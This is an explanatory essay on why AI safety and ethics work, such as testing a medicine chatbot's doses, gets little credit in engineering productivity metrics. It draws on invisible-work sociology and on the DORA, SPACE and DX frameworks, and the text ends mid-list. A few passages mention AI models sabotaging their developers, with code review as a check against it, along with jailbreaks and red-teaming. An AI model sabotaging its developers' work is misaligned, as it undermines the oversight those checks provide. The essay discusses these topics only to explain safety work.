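# Why safety and ethics work is hard to see in engineering productivity metrics

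## What the work is and how engineers are assessed

Safety and ethics work in an AI company means finding out how a system might harm people and making that harm less likely. Software engineers do much of it, some as their whole job and some alongside building products. Their employers assess them much as they assess other engineers, using goals, dashboard metrics, and written reviews of the past six months or year by the engineers and their managers. These methods suit work that produces something finished, such as a feature or a launch. A test or a warning often leads to something smaller or prevents an accident, so the engineer responsible can look less productive than a colleague who spent the same months building.

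In this invented example, Ruth and Daniel are engineers at a company that is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Ruth spends the quarter building a test that scores the chatbot's replies to several thousand questions about doses against answers that pharmacists have checked. Late in the quarter, the test shows that the chatbot sometimes gives adult doses for small children, and the company postpones the launch by three weeks while other engineers fix the fault. Daniel spends the quarter working on the chatbot's features. At the end of March, the company's records list forty merged code changes for Daniel and three for Ruth, and they also list the late launch under Ruth's name.

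### Preventive, evaluative and oversight work

Preventive work is done before a harmful event to make it less likely or less severe. Engineers check training data, the material from which a model learns, for private records or dangerous instructions. They run drills for incidents such as the theft of a model. They also build safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists several against the misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These include classifier guards, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and controls on which trusted users may work without those guards.

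Evaluative work finds out whether a system is safe or fair. A bias test might give a hiring tool two identical CVs under different names and compare the scores. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone do serious harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background make weapons capable of such harm. In red-teaming, people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Anthropic wants its own red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes, which pay for discovered flaws. Ethics workers, who try to bring fairness, privacy or accountability into products, spend their days on more routine tasks. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) mentions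 building and improving datasets, fairness evaluations, and ethics reviews of products.

Those reviews are already oversight work, which means checking, approving or blocking what other people or AI systems produce. Its most common form is code review. An engineer proposes a change to the shared codebase (a pull request, or "merge request" in some companies), and a colleague reads it and either approves it or asks for corrections before it goes in. In a launch review, security, privacy, legal or safety staff decide whether a whole product may ship. Code review can also serve as a check on AI systems. Anthropic names it among the measures that AI developers are likely to need against sabotage by their own models.

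A piece of work can be of more than one kind. Ruth's test is evaluative, but it also becomes part of oversight once a launch review relies on it. Some companies write this link into policy. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, required stricter safeguards and a follow-up assessment for a model whose capabilities had passed a set threshold. Such a rule deliberately allows an engineer who runs a test to delay the work of many colleagues.

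### Goals and metrics

Assessment starts with goals. Many companies align their teams around a North Star metric, a single number such as revenue or monthly users, and each team sets targets that should improve it. If the number is monthly users, the health assistant's team will have a launch date as a goal, and Daniel's features will be part of meeting it. Safety work can have goals too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals on its public safety roadmap, one of which was to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

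Companies track progress with dashboards, which are pages of charts built from the records of their software tools. The figures on them fall into three simple classes, which researchers and consultants have combined into various named frameworks.

An input metric counts what goes into the work, such as hours, tool use or AI tokens, the fragments of text that companies count to measure how much a model reads and writes. Meta had an official dashboard of token use for software engineers, according to reporting by The Information that Fortune (2026) relayed in April. In September the company told its engineers in a memo that token counts would no longer be part of their evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*. Managers were to look at the quality of output, the speed of work, and the complexity and scope of the problems an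 engineer takes on, according to *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准* (Long Yue, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the memo. Amazon's October guideline for engineers calls counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" as gauges of productivity, but still lets managers use figures on AI adoption as "input metrics", with care, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

An output metric counts what a person or team produces: lines of code, merged changes, launches. GitLab, a company whose software other firms use to store and review code, publishes its own method in GitLab's *Engineering Metrics*. Its merge request rate is, in essence, a division:

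merge request rate = merge requests in a month ÷ people in the group

A group of eight that merges 96 changes in a month has a rate of 12 per person. The calculation includes only changes to projects listed as contributing to the product. GitLab also counts the code reviews each person completes, so at least one form of oversight work has its own output metric.

GitLab computes the merge request rate for groups, but others apply similar measures to individuals. Open Core Ventures' *Performance Evaluation*, an investor's guidance for young software companies, recommends a baseline of 20 merged changes a month for each engineer and says that productive engineers will meet it and unproductive ones will not. Daniel, who merges about 13 changes a month, and Ruth, who merges one, both fall below that baseline.

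An outcome metric measures the effect on users, the business or the world. Examples include revenue, monthly users and the number of people a product has injured. A department can have both outcome and output targets. GitLab, for example, has asked its customer support department for at least 95% satisfaction, which is an outcome, and at least one merge request a month, which is an output.

Companies can't easily assess engineers by outcomes alone. In *Measuring developer productivity?* (2023), Gergely Orosz and Kent Beck describe software engineering as a sequence: effort (planning, coding) produces output (a feature, a design document), which changes how customers behave, which brings value such as revenue back to the company. They argue that measuring earlier in this sequence is easier but more likely to have unintended consequences. Measuring profit gives everyone the same aim, but nobody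 can work out how much of it each engineer contributed. Ruth's contribution is even harder to measure, because the monthly-user count reflects the three weeks when the assistant was not on sale, but not the harmful doses that her test kept children from receiving.

### From self-assessment to pay

Companies rate engineers on written self-reviews as well as numbers. Engineers usually write these reviews once or twice a year. *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amazon asks corporate employees for three to five accomplishments, which its guideline defines as projects, goals, initiatives or process improvements "that show the impact of your work". The guideline invites employees to include risks they took that did not succeed, and the review helps to set their future pay. The career site developing.dev describes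 the self-review at large technology companies as an exhaustive list of an engineer's impact over the last six to twelve months. The self-review matters a great deal because a manager may not know about some of the engineer's work, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Writing a Performance Self Review for Software Engineers* gives this as a reason to write it carefully.

Colleagues then add their reviews, and the manager uses the material to set a provisional rating. Managers usually rate engineers against a career ladder, a document that sets out what the company expects at each level, from junior engineer upwards. Will Larson, an engineering manager, describes this system in *Designations, levels and calibrations* and notes that peer reviews help to reveal mentoring and leadership that might otherwise go unnoticed. GitLab's *Talent Assessment* suggests giving 60% of the weight to the responsibilities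 and skills of the particular job and 40% to competencies that the company expects of everyone. GitLab expects about a quarter of staff to exceed expectations, 60 to 65% to meet them and 10% to fall short or still be growing into a role, though it does not force ratings to match those shares.

Managers then calibrate their ratings, comparing them across teams so that the same work earns the same rating under different bosses. They rarely have time to discuss everybody. GitLab tells them to discuss at least the people with the highest marks for both performance and growth potential and those with the lowest for both, and to bring evidence such as feedback from other departments and "performance against metrics over time". Most people in the middle can therefore keep their own manager's rating without discussion. For the people the meeting does discuss, Larson warns that how well a manager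 presents can count for more than the work itself, and he would have everyone read the written reviews in silence instead of listening to a pitch. Ruth's manager would have to explain to people who have never seen the test why a three-week delay was a good result.

Promotion and pay depend on the rating. Meta's 2026 system has four grades, with two reviews and two bonus payments a year, according to Angelo (2026), in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort*. The company expected to put about 20% of employees in the top grade, which pays 200% of the base bonus, and 70% in the second, which pays 115%. About 7% would receive up to half the base bonus and 3% would receive nothing, while a few exceptional performers could receive 300%. With an illustrative base bonus of $20,000, an employee in the top grade would receive $17,000 more than one in the second.

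The process is also slow. GitLab's assessment for its 2026 financial year covered work from February 2025 to January 2026. Staff wrote their self-assessments in January, managers rated them at the end of that month, and calibration took all of February. New salaries and promotions took effect on 1 May, about fifteen months after the earliest work they were meant to reward.

### Task, trace, indicator, assessment, reward

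The path from work to reward has five stages. The task is what somebody does. It may leave a trace, which is any record of it, such as a merged change, a comment, a report or a line in the minutes. Somebody turns some of these traces into indicators, such as a count on a dashboard or a claim in a self-assessment. The assessment is the judgement managers reach after seeing the indicators, and the reward is the money, promotion or standing that follows. Credit can be lost between any two stages, and credit lost early is hard to recover later. Sociologists of work use the term "invisible work" for work that the indicators do not show or that the organisation does not reward.

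Applied to the invented case, the steps look like this:

| Step | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tests whether the assistant gives safe doses | Builds the assistant's features |
| Trace | Three merged changes, a test report, a new launch date | Forty merged changes, a launched product |
| Indicator | One merged change a month, or none if the test code sits in a project the dashboard leaves out | About 13 merged changes a month |
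| Assessment | Her manager has to argue that the delay was worth it | His manager can cite the count and the launch |
| Reward | Depends on whether the argument persuades the other managers | Follows from the rating with little dispute |

Whether Ruth gets a poor rating depends on her formal role. If the company employs her as a safety tester and her career ladder reflects that, finding the fault is the job her manager rates her on. If she is a product engineer who took on the test because nobody else would, her record for the same quarter looks much worse.

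Visibility also depends on the kind of work. A safety research paper carries its authors' names and collects citations, and the makers of a released testing tool can count its users. Both pass through the five steps about as easily as a product feature does. Evaluations used in a published document, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, leave a public record, though it may not show who ran which test. Checking and advising leave much less of a record. A reviewer may persuade a team in a ten-minute conversation not to collect data it does not need. That conversation produces no change to merge or feature to launch, and by the next self-assessment the team may remember the decision as its own.

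## How organisations come to see some work and overlook other work

Research on invisible work began with housework and volunteering. In *Invisible Work*, the sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels (1987) argued that people ordinarily use "work" to mean what they have to do to earn money. Housework falls outside that meaning, so they value it less. They also tend to believe that everyone should contribute to society by working, so a person whose activity doesn't count as work loses moral standing as well as pay. Daniels wanted "work" to include the effort of holding daily life together and of building and maintaining institutions. She thought people who noticed this effort would have more respect for those who make it.

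A salaried engineer is paid for everything she does in working hours, so only the "have to" part of the argument applies to her. If Ruth is a product engineer who volunteered for the dose test, her manager can see the test as something she chose to do with time she was supposed to spend on the features.

Researchers have since applied the term to so many kinds of labour that Hatton (2017), in *Mechanisms of invisibility*, found little agreement on what it means or what causes it. Meluso, Casari and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, use it both for work that is not visible and for work that is not rewarded. In their account, work is fully visible only if somebody records it and shares the record, and if other people can find and understand it. Work can be visible and still go unrewarded. For example, a manager may have read every page of an engineer's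 bias test and still rate her on merged changes. She would benefit from a different rating rule rather than a better record of the test.

### Seeing work through indicators

Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, also sociologists, made a broader claim in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999): "No work is inherently either visible or invisible." People judge whether somebody is working from indicators such as straining muscles, a finished object or a change in the state of things. These indicators differ between settings, and people argue over them.

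The essay, reprinted in German in Star's collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), takes one example from Mary Kathleen Driscoll's study of a convent. Outsiders ask the nuns to pray for people who are ill or in trouble, and there is always a waiting list. Nuns who are too old to scrub floors can still pray, even from bed, and the rest of the convent can see the list getting shorter. In a place where nobody regarded prayer as work, the same women would look idle. Star and Strauss also describe a consultant who comes to cut costs and sees secretaries chatting. The secretaries may be passing on information that keeps their bosses' dealings smooth, or building up the goodwill that gets an unusual request through quickly, but the consultant thinks they have too little to do.

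Much safety and ethics work also looks like reading and talking. Some of it has an equivalent of the nuns' list. A launch-review team, for example, has a queue, and its manager can see how fast the queue moves. An engineer who reads through training data for problems that nobody has reported has no such queue. If she finds nothing, other people cannot easily tell whether she searched carefully or wasted the week.

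Star and Strauss describe several ways that workers or their work become invisible. In domestic service, employers see the product of the work but overlook the person who does it. They cite Judith Rollins, a sociologist who took jobs as a maid for her research. Her employers watched the cleaning closely, yet held private conversations in front of her as if she weren't there. Another domestic worker had spent years writing down her own recipes and table decorations in a book, which her employer borrowed when the job ended and never returned.

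Something similar happens to the people who label violent or abusive text so that engineers at AI companies can train a filter to block it. The company can measure and announce the filter's accuracy, but few of its users know that the labellers exist. Lange, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note in *Invisible Labor* that public accounts of social media platforms have long left out the paid moderators who remove harmful posts. These workers go uncredited from the start, because any record of their work carries somebody else's name or no name.

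People see nurses, secretaries and parents at work without noticing what the work involves. Doctors and patients see a nurse on the ward all day and think of what she does as care in general. Similarly, colleagues of an ethics worker who sits in on a product team's weekly meeting know her well and would say that she "does ethics". They don't see her reading the design the evening before, working out which users it could harm, and deciding which of her objections is worth trying the team's patience for.

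Managers far from the workplace who rely on numbers can lose sight of both the workers and the work. They divide up money and staff by the numbers, and people who have never watched the work can change how valuable it looks by changing what they count. Star and Strauss cite research by Yrjö and Ritva Engeström on cleaners in Finnish companies. The standard for good cleaning was based on visible dirt and a fixed schedule for each task. It worked poorly once people began to worry about bacteria, air quality and allergies, none of which can be judged by looking at a floor. A company that judges its safety reviewers by how many reviews they finish on time uses a similar standard. A reviewer who finds a subtle fault in the fifth hour of reading will finish fewer reviews than a colleague who stops after one hour.

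These are illustrations, and Star and Strauss do not estimate how often any of this happens. Their argument does rule out a neutral measure that would show all of a company's work, because whoever picks the indicators also decides what will be seen as work. They point out that in domestic service the employer makes that decision.

### Articulation work and glue work

Strauss and others used the term articulation work for the coordinating and repairing that lets other people's tasks fit together, including getting a project back on course after something unexpected happens. Plans usually omit this work because the people who write them list the tasks and assume they will fit together. Star and Strauss adopt Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone's distinction between cooperative work, which joins up tasks that different people carry out, and articulation work, which deals with the consequences of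 splitting the tasks between them. Articulation work can also require more articulation work. For example, if two teams meet to settle a disagreement, somebody has to arrange the meeting, find out beforehand what each team wants, and check afterwards that both understood the result in the same way.

Ruth's test showed that the chatbot gave adult doses for small children. The pharmacists then had to agree on age limits, the lawyers had to reword a warning, and the launch manager had to find a new date. Ruth brought them together, noticed that two groups of engineers were working from different age limits, and ran the test again after each fix. The engineers' fixes are recorded as merged changes, but there is no record that Ruth kept the chatbot from having two contradictory limits, because that mistake never reached the code.

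Software engineers call much of this glue work. Tanya Reilly's talk *Being Glue* (2019) gives examples: noticing that a colleague is stuck and helping, spotting a gap in a design document, showing new people how things are done, and getting teams to talk to each other. Projects fail without it. Reilly describes an engineer who does this work well and whose project succeeds, but who then learns that her technical contribution was too small to earn promotion. Companies expect glue work from senior engineers and praise it as leadership, but for a junior engineer it can replace the coding that managers judge her on. Glue work is a broader term than articulation work because it includes mentoring, and it overlaps with oversight work when an engineer checks other people's designs for faults.

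Lange and colleagues studied similar tasks in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and propose changes to. They wrote to 274 contributors and interviewed 19, from projects that had won grants or awards. They counted all work except code as invisible labour, including answering questions on forums, and concluded that this labour keeps contributors from leaving and makes for good leadership. Interviews can show that contributors believe this, but showing that the labour keeps people in a project would require comparing projects with more of it to projects with less.

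### How much work goes unseen

Meluso and colleagues tried to measure invisible labor in open-source development. Between January and June 2022, they recruited 142 open-source developers through Twitter and asked them about projects they had worked on with others over the previous two years. They advertised the survey as being about receiving credit and avoided the phrase "invisible labor" in the recruitment notices and questions, because it might have attracted people who already held strong views.

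In the central part, respondents rated on a five-point scale how often two or more people knew that they performed these tasks, how often one other person knew, and how often nobody else knew. The researchers expected the first question to pull the later answers towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. To make use of this, they showed the questions in that order to a random part of the sample and in reverse to the rest, and treated the two sets of answers as a range within which the truth probably lay.

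The order affected the ratings. Developers who began with "two or more people" rated it most common for one other person to know about their work and least common for nobody to know. Those who began with "nobody else" rated all three situations as about equally common. Meluso and colleagues averaged the two groups, converted the three ratings to proportions, and concluded that about two in three tasks are invisible.

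That figure depends heavily on how they calculated it. They counted a task as invisible if nobody else knew of it or if only one other person did, so the calculation comes to roughly this:

share invisible = (rating for "nobody" + rating for "one person") ÷ (sum of all three ratings)

A developer who has no clear idea and answers "sometimes", or 3 out of 5, to every question gets (3 + 3) ÷ 9, or two thirds, which is the headline result. If the calculation counted only the tasks that nobody else knew about, the share would drop to about a third. When one colleague knows about a task, it may well reach the engineer's review if that colleague is her manager, but nobody will remember it if the colleague is a teammate who leaves before the next assessment.

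The second headline figure is 50.1%, which the abstract gives as the share of labour that is uncompensated and the results section gives as the share that receives credit. Either way, it is about half. "Compensated" here means only that the project told someone what the developer had done, not that the developer was paid. On a five-point scale, the average answers were 3.07 for how many projects gave credit and 2.96 for how many tasks earned it, both very close to the midpoint.

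Developers who said that more people knew about their work also said that they received credit more often, with a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Other factors must therefore account for much of the difference in credit between developers. Those who were asked about "nobody else" first rated credit as 30.5% more important than the others did, with a margin of 19.5 points either way. Thinking first about unseen work seems to make people care more about recognition, although question order explained only about 6% of the variation in their answers.

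All of this is self-reported from memory. Developers may overrate how much they did alone, and nobody checked their answers against project records. Respondents volunteered through a social network, but the survey's makers assumed a random sample when they calculated the 5.5% margin of error, so it is a poor guide to how well the results represent open-source developers in general. Many of those developers are also volunteers without a manager or a performance rating, so the results shouldn't be applied to engineers at an AI company, who have both.

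Software can sometimes record overlooked work directly. Meluso and colleagues cite a study by Toxtli and colleagues, who used a browser plug-in to log the activity of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers spent nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks. The method suits Mechanical Turk because the whole job happens in a browser. A plug-in would have recorded Ruth writing her test but not her talks with the pharmacists.

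Written comments in the survey help explain why some kinds of work get less recognition. One developer complained that GitHub, where many projects host their code, listed people as contributors only for code changes, and not for code review, translation or sorting bug reports. GitHub has gradually widened what its contribution graph counts, but the graph cannot include work done outside the site. A contributor to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, wrote that writing new code is much easier than reviewing or debugging someone else's, and that reviewers deserve more of the credit. Only 19% of respondents were dissatisfied with how often they received recognition. Some respondents had no interest in it, and one called people who care about it "the problem with open source", but an engineer whose bonus depends on a rating is less free to be indifferent.

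### Who ends up with the work

The survey collected no information on gender or nationality, partly to protect respondents' anonymity, so it cannot show who does the unseen tasks. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Linda Babcock, Maria Recalde and colleagues (2017) used laboratory experiments to examine who does non-promotable tasks, which help the organisation but do little for the career of the person doing them.

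Participants were put into small groups, and each group had a short time in which one member could volunteer. Everybody earned more if someone did, but the volunteer earned less than the other members. Women volunteered more often than men in mixed groups, but the difference disappeared in single-sex groups. This fits better with the idea that everyone in a mixed group expects a woman to volunteer, so men can wait, than with the idea that women simply like such tasks more or are more generous. If either were the reason, women would have volunteered more in single-sex groups too.

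In a further experiment, another participant could ask one member of the group to volunteer. Both men and women asked women more often, and women were more likely to agree. A manager who assigns safety tasks by asking for volunteers, or by asking whoever usually says yes, could unintentionally produce the same pattern, which is one reason some companies consider rotating or rewarding such tasks. The experiments involved small sums and a task that took almost no effort. They show how a group can settle on one kind of person for a thankless job, but not how large the effect is among engineers choosing between a bias test and a product feature, or whether safety work is thankless in a particular company.

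### What workers can lose by becoming visible

The researchers who did most to establish invisible work as a subject of study warned companies against recording everything. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied people at work with computers, explained why in *Making Work Visible* (1995), which Star and Strauss summarise. Visibility can bring legitimacy and rescue people from obscurity. But it can also turn a flexible activity into a fixed description, let managers watch their staff more closely, and add to the time everyone spends on reporting.

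The fullest example comes from nursing. Hospitals routinely threw away nursing records after patients went home, so little record remained of what nurses had done. A group at the University of Iowa set out to name and classify all of this work. More than 300 nurses and nursing researchers contributed to the Nursing Interventions Classification, which defines each thing nurses do for patients, lists the activities involved and cites the research behind it. The classification was incorporated into patient-record software and a medical thesaurus at the US National Library of Medicine. The nurses wanted a record that would support research and establish nursing as a profession in its own right.

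Geoffrey Bowker, Stefan Timmermans and Star studied the project and found that its makers had to keep compromising. A detailed list gives hospitals more to check and nurses more forms to fill in, a danger that Ina Wagner's research on nursing information systems also found. The list can also leave experienced nurses less room for judgement if managers treat it as instructions. The nurses therefore wanted recognition but also wanted to keep some of their work vague. Star and Strauss distinguish recording that a nurse sat with a dying patient from specifying what the nurse should say.

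Describing work in detail can also expose it to cuts. A company that wants to outsource tasks or give them to cheaper staff first needs a complete description of them, and workers who write one to protect themselves may be supplying what it needs. But leaving work invisible does not protect it from cuts either. Star and Strauss also point to cleaners and filing clerks who use considerable judgement in jobs that look unskilled. A firm that cannot see this judgement may give the contract to the lowest bidder and discover only later what it has lost. An executive may ask why an AI system cannot do an ethics team's work if the team describes it as a checklist, or ask what the team does if it leaves no description.

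Some work also depends on privacy. Star and Strauss mention teachers and nurses who quietly treat a pupil or patient as a whole person, in ways the categories on a form don't capture. They warn that compulsory reporting can destroy the informal exchanges through which people learn from each other. An engineer may mention a half-formed worry about a product to an ethics colleague over lunch, but he is less likely to do so if the conversation will appear under his name in the launch file. Nobody in this literature measured how many such conversations a reporting rule prevents, but losing them would matter a great deal to preventive work because worries are easiest to act on early.

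The nursing case suggests that visibility helps most when managers already use records to decide pay or staffing and the work has no record. A brief entry often provides most of that benefit. For example, "Advised four teams on data collection, about six days in the quarter" gives Ruth's manager something to cite without exposing the engineers who came to her. Each further detail adds less recognition and more risk. The drawbacks outweigh the benefit once she has to list every question she put to each team, because she then has to write for an audience, her colleagues have reason to avoid her, and the next reviewer may feel bound to ask the same questions about a different product.

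Detail is useful when other people need it to do their jobs. The engineers who fix the chatbot need the exact question that produced the wrong dose, and a later tester needs to know which questions Ruth tried. Even then, timing matters. Star and Strauss recommend that systems for sharing work let people keep some results private for a while, as scientists do with findings they are not ready to announce. A red-teamer who finds a way past a model's safeguards has a stronger reason to wait, since anyone who reads the report before the repair could use the method. Her best work that month may therefore have to stay hidden from most of her colleagues until the repair is made.

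## What software productivity metrics record of safety work

Most figures on an engineering dashboard come from records that software tools keep automatically. The version control system stores every change to the code, the deployment system logs each release to users, the incident tracker lists failures, and AI tools log how much each person uses them. Some companies also survey their engineers. Ruth's dose test affects a metric only if it changes one of these records.

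### Lines of code and merged changes

Version control lists the lines an engineer adds or removes in each change, and a dashboard adds them up for a person or a team. The total depends on what the company counts. Ruth's test has a few hundred lines of code and a data file with several thousand questions and answers. If the dashboard counts data files, she appears to have written thousands of lines on the afternoon she uploaded the pharmacists' answers. If it ignores them, her whole quarter comes to a few hundred. An engineer who makes a product safer by deleting the code that collects home addresses gets no credit, or a negative total if the company subtracts removed lines.

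Companies that distrust lines of code often count merged pull requests instead, or commits, the smaller sets of edits that make up a pull request. Neither count includes a dangerous change that a reviewer stopped. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, by Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, warns that even these simple counts suffer from missing data and measurement errors. The counts also leave out the benefits of brainstorming and pair programming. The paper advises never rewarding or penalising a developer on activity counts alone.

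In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that merged pull requests per engineer per day at the company had risen 67% as staff adopted Claude Code, its coding tool. The company called pull requests an incomplete measure but a "close proxy" for shipping features, fixing bugs and delighting users faster. Some safety work consists of fixing bugs, but nothing on that list covers finding out whether a product is dangerous.

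Counts of lines of code rose much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity and said that it does not reward people for lines of code. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Kwa (2026), writing for the AI evaluator METR, calculated from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

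When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, Claude was writing 90% of the company's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reported another figure from the filing: daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the June and October figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Few managers would conclude that each engineer had become five times as valuable. Investors may have learned less from the filing about what safety costs the company. After a close reading of it, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

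Writing code faster can also widen the gap in merged changes between two engineers who are both working well. Suppose AI agents let Ruth and Daniel write code eight times faster and change nothing else. If Daniel spends 80% of his time writing code, he now needs 30% of the time for the same work (20% plus an eighth of 80%), and merges about 133 changes a quarter instead of 40. If Ruth spends 20% of her time writing code, she still needs 82.5% of the time, and merges between three and four changes instead of three. Daniel used to merge about 13 times as many changes as Ruth and now merges about 37 times as many, because AI sped up his slowest task but not hers, which is agreeing the right answers with pharmacists.

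### DORA's delivery measures

DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, is a research programme that has studied how teams deliver software since 2014. Its five metrics are now an industry standard. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines them roughly as follows, where "production" means the live system that users reach:

- **Change lead time** is the time from when an engineer commits a change to when it runs in production.
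- **Deployment frequency** is the number of releases to production in a given period.
- **Failed deployment recovery time** is how long the team takes to recover from a release that fails and needs immediate intervention.
- **Change fail rate** is the number of releases that need immediate intervention, divided by all releases.
- **Deployment rework rate** is the number of unplanned releases made because of an incident in production, divided by all releases.

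Suppose Ruth's company planned to launch the chatbot on Monday 9 March and release an update every Monday after that. Her test delays the launch to 30 March. The table compares this with two quarters in which nobody runs the test and the chatbot launches on time with the fault. In one, a parent reports the wrong dose on launch day and engineers release an emergency fix six hours later. In the other, nobody reports anything.

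| January to March | Ruth's test delays the launch | No test, fault noticed at once | No test, fault not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Lead time of a change committed on 2 March | 28 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Change fail rate | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Rework rate | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Recovery time | No failure | 6 hours | No failure |

Deployment frequency and lead time look worse with Ruth's work in both comparisons. Her change fail rate and rework rate look better only when compared with the quarter in which somebody noticed the fault. The table's best figures come from the quarter that was worst for children, when the fault was live and nobody had reported it.

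The company also cannot observe how the quarter would have gone without the tests. One launch without a failure is little evidence that testing helped, but a company that releases hundreds of changes could compare products with and without such tests. A lower change fail rate among the tested products would be some evidence that the tests helped. The credit would go to teams, because DORA designed the metrics for one application or service at a time. Harvey lists large language models among the products the metrics suit, and advises against combining figures from teams whose work differs.

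DORA's research suggests that careful work need not slow a team down. Harvey reports that speed and stability go together for most teams, and that top performers do well on all five metrics. In *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, Harvey (2026) writes that the change fail rate did not correlate significantly with DORA's other measures in 2014, and that the researchers left it out of that year's definition of performance. The following year, they found that high performers were both fast and stable.

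One way to get both is to make smaller changes, which engineers can understand more easily and recover from faster if they fail. The company could do something similar by running Ruth's test automatically on every change from January onwards. Daniel would then learn about a wrong dose on the day he introduced it, and the launch might go ahead on time. This works for checks that a machine can repeat, but it helps less with a launch review in which people have to decide whether a product should exist, or with the first run of a new test, which may find faults that have built up over months.

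### Harms that do not look like outages

When a server stops responding, it produces error messages, and monitoring software alerts an engineer within minutes. If a chatbot recommends an adult dose of a medicine for a four-year-old, the reply arrives at normal speed with no error message, so the software can't distinguish it from a correct one. The same is true of a hiring tool that scores women lower, or a model that repeats someone's medical history from its training data.

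The DORA definitions depend on somebody noticing a problem and treating it as urgent. A release counts as failed if it requires immediate intervention, such as reversing the change. If a newspaper shows eight months later that a lending model has turned down people from certain districts, the company may spend a year fixing the problem without any release counting as a failure. In 2023, DORA also narrowed its recovery measure to exclude failures with outside causes, such as a data centre outage. This made it a better measure of software delivery, but it also excludes the theft of a model and cases where a user bypasses the safeguards of a model that nobody has changed for weeks.

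Broader reliability measures have a similar gap. DORA added availability in 2018 and widened it to reliability in 2021, to include latency, performance and scalability. Forsgren and colleagues define an incident as a service being unavailable or not performing as its service-level agreement promises. A company could include safety in such an agreement, for example by promising that no sampled reply will recommend too high a dose for the patient's age. A reply that did so would then count as an incident, with a severity level and a recovery time. But someone would still have to sample the replies, and a team that sampled more of them would find more incidents.

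When tools log errors automatically, prevention can be easy to see. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousandfold. Anthropic could measure the drop because software had counted the errors before and after. In a retrospective check, it also found that an automated reviewer reading every change to its code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is evidence for a form of oversight work, but the check relied on a list of incidents, so it could not include harms that nobody had logged.

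### The SPACE framework

Forsgren and colleagues published SPACE in 2021 for companies that were trying to capture productivity in a single number. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. SPACE has no formula or overall score. A company picks a few metrics from at least three of the five dimensions and should include at least one based on people's perceptions, such as survey responses. The metrics should be in tension with each other, because a team rated only on story points, which are estimates of the work a task involves, will put off helping other teams or training newcomers.

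Code review shows how much the choice of metric matters. A company can count the reviews each person completes (activity), time them (performance), rate how thoughtful they are (communication), ask developers whether they get too many (satisfaction), or measure how often reviews interrupt other work (efficiency). A slow, careful reviewer scores poorly on the count and the timing but can score highly on thoughtfulness, which the company has to ask somebody to judge because no tool logs it.

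The framework gives more weight to invisible work than the other measures do. It lists mentoring, morale building and knowledge sharing as work that metrics often miss, and treats this work as just as important as what companies usually measure. It cites Suchman's *Making Work Visible* and notes that invisible work and articulation work are difficult to measure. The substitutes it suggests are how easily people can find documents and experts, how quickly teams integrate their work, how good reviews are, who is connected to whom, and how long newcomers take to settle in. A map of connections might show Ruth between the engineers, the pharmacists and the lawyers, if it includes people outside engineering.

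This invisible work mostly benefits other developers, and through them the company. The child who might have received the wrong dose is neither a developer nor a customer. Of the five SPACE dimensions, performance comes closest to covering harm to that child, with example metrics such as the absence of bugs, service health and customer satisfaction. But a company could follow SPACE without measuring harm to outsiders. Some efficiency metrics, such as the number of handoffs in a process, would even count against Ruth, because she added two when she brought in the pharmacists and the lawyers.

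A company that wants to use SPACE for safety can add its own metrics, and Forsgren and colleagues point out that adding a metric shows staff what the company values. Their examples for engineers who handle outages include the number of issues that monitoring systems catch. It would be a small step to also count serious faults that tests catch before launch, including the one Ruth found. The count might not name her, though, because they also recommend that companies report only anonymous figures for teams or groups and leave individual analysis to developers who choose it, which would protect her from being judged on poor figures but also keep her from getting credit for good ones.

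### DX Core 4

DX sells software for measuring developer productivity, and its Core 4 framework combines DORA, SPACE and a survey of developers' experience. Forsgren and Storey are among its creators. It has four key metrics:

- **Speed** is the number of pull requests merged per engineer, which DX says companies should not apply to individuals.
- **Effectiveness** is an index from a survey about what helps or hinders developers.
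- **Quality** is the change failure rate.
- **Impact** is the percentage of time spent on new capabilities.

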